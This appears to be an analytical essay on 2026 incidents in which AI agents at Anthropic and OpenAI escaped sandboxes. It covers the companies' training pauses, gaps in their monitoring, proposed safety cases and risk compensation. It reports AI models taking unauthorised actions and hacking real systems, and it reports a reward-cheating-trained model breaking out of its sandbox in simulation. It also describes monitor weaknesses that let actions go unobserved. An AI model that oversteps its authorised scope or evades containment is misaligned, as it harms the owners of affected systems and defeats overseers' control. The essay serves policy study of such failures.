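In August the UK AI Security Institute reported a different type of failure. For a test, it had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access without the usual safeguards, and the model took several actions that nobody had authorised. Because the model was not isolated, its own behaviour was the main protection left.

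Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these problems may have been minor, but they suggest the lack of earlier reports was a poor guide to how well sandboxes worked.

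### Misconfiguration, deliberate choice or complacency

The strongest evidence in the documents is of companies deliberately reducing safeguards. Both companies say they tested models without their usual protections to find out what the models could do. This is close to risk compensation, since the testers accepted less protection to get a more accurate result. But safety policies gave them good reason to run such tests, and a company without a sandbox might have run some anyway.

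The need for accurate results is a weaker excuse for the lack of monitoring than for the lack of classifiers. A classifier that blocks an attack changes the result of a hacking test, but a monitor can alert staff when an agent leaves its assigned target without changing the result. OpenAI and Anthropic could have measured their models' full abilities while monitoring where the agents went.

Ordinary misconfiguration explains how the models in Anthropic's three incidents reached the internet, but it explains much less of the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws. It also does not explain why nobody noticed the problem for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense".

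The evidence for complacency is mixed. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue, which suggests they trusted the sandbox too much. But they may have misunderstood the alert, and another team had information that the people handling the July 5 security incident lacked. Monitoring of these tests had never been thorough enough, and the companies' reports do not show that it had declined after a quiet period.

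A failure in Anthropic's safeguards for released models raises the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's disclosure, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The filters had been missing from the beginning, so fading attention did not cause the gap, but the lack of obvious harm may have helped it last.

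Confidence in the sandbox seems to have affected where Anthropic looked for danger more than how careful it was overall. In April 2026, before it knew about any of the breaches, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and brought them back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits that its work on containment and monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Tests with only fictional targets had seemed low-risk.

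### What stopped and what resumed

Both companies slowed some of their work when they learned that their sandboxes had failed. Most of it restarted within weeks.

| Work | What happened | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Stopped on July 23 | By August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Paused for several weeks | Mostly by August 31 |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks in summer | By August 18 |
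| OpenAI's largest planned training run | On hold in August | August 28 |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Paused after a September incident | October 1 |

Anthropic restarted its evaluations with a new classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox had no unintended internet connection. Some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier at the end of August.

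Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's summer pause applied only to its largest training runs, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra six days later.

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, which uncovered previously unknown flaws. It fixed these and resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day pause was one of two between July 20 and October 1, which together lasted about 25 days.

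The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's claim that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This assurance is limited because agents had reached the internet during the tests, so OpenAI was relying partly on its monitors to detect an escape. METR and Redwood had also found several weaknesses earlier in 2026, including one that could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by October 22.

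Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company thus held back a product as well as strengthening the barriers around its research.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and tighter filters, and made both models available to ordinary subscribers. Within three months of its first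 Critical-level release, OpenAI was selling a model with the same cybersecurity rating at a quarter of Astra's price for the same amount of text.

### Was it public pressure?

Anthropic first responded by stopping its cyber evaluations, probably mainly because it had lost confidence in containment. It stopped them on the day it found suspicious transcripts, a week before it told the public. OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had already drawn attention to the problem, so Anthropic may have expected criticism, but nobody outside the company was yet demanding answers about these breaches.

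OpenAI's summer pause had at least two causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the pause followed both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI had learned that its barriers were weaker than it thought and that its next model might do more damage if they failed, and either would have been a reason to slow down.

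Political pressure increased later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, after the company had announced the pause, and other states asked it to preserve documents. After Anthropic's August 31 report, the office of US Rep. Casar questioned in a letter whether Anthropic would ever have found the breaches on its own. The doubt is reasonable, since Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. This pressure came too late to explain the first stoppages, but it may have encouraged the companies to add safeguards and publish more information, and it may have contributed to OpenAI's September pause.

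In an August update, OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had an interest in making its response look substantial, and it did not say how much its research had slowed. The expense and delays also gave it a reason to end the pauses quickly. The pauses may have been short because of rapid repairs, commercial pressure or both.

### A safety case before training

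Some researchers want companies to justify their confidence before such failures occur. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but the Hugging Face attack happened before deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including to train. Under a strict version, a company could not start its largest training runs until a reviewer had accepted its argument.

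A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have had to include evidence that the machines were offline, and a simple connection check might have shown that they were not. OpenAI's sandbox would have been harder to fault, because the company had tested it and did not know about the flaws. But a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, and would have learned that the chain-of-thought monitors were not running.

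Safety cases are harder to write for training, because developers can't fully test a model's abilities before they create it. They would have to predict its abilities from smaller models, or pause training at intervals to test the model and update the safety case. A safety case could also become a formality if the developers were determined to start training, so the reviewer would need the independence and authority to refuse approval.

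Companies have adopted some parts of this approach. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" in some circumstances, explaining how the company had reduced the risk of models pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default after a severe alert, whereas in June on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

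### Does safety work speed up AI?

OpenAI restarted training after strengthening its barriers, so safety work helped development continue. Researchers disagree about whether making the models themselves safer has a similar effect, and whether that would be bad.

Trammell, whose model of risk compensation appears earlier, suggests that human-feedback training may be an example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI act as people intend, but it also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. It is hard to know how much the method sped up AI development, because companies already had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions.

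*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (Guest and colleagues, 2023) warns of a "dangerous valley" in which partial progress on alignment makes the world less safe than either less or more progress would. For example, a company might hold back a model that often ignores instructions but release one that misbehaves only in rare and serious situations. A company might also overlook such a problem. In its later assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

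The opposing view is that a safer system is worth having sooner, because people can use it for medicine, science and security with less danger, and because rivals may build a less safe one if careful developers wait. An Anthropic experiment provides some evidence that safety work can make a model considerably less dangerous. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the developer ran these tests itself and in simulation, they do not show how much safer the released models are in practice.

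OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0 percent for Astra. OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". If customers respond by giving Astra more work and checking it less, they will offset some of the improvement.

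In Trammell's model, safety work backfires only when developers are already holding back a lot. The pauses, limited releases and shelved model of 2026 suggest that they are holding back more than when he wrote, so better safety could lead them to take more risk. But the improvement OpenAI reports would be hard to cancel completely. Suppose Astra's real failure rate is 1 percent instead of zero, and people give it ten times as many difficult tasks as they gave Sol. The number of times the model exceeds its authority would still fall by almost 80 percent. The gain would disappear only if people gave Astra 48 times as many tasks, or if each failure did much more harm because the model is more capable.
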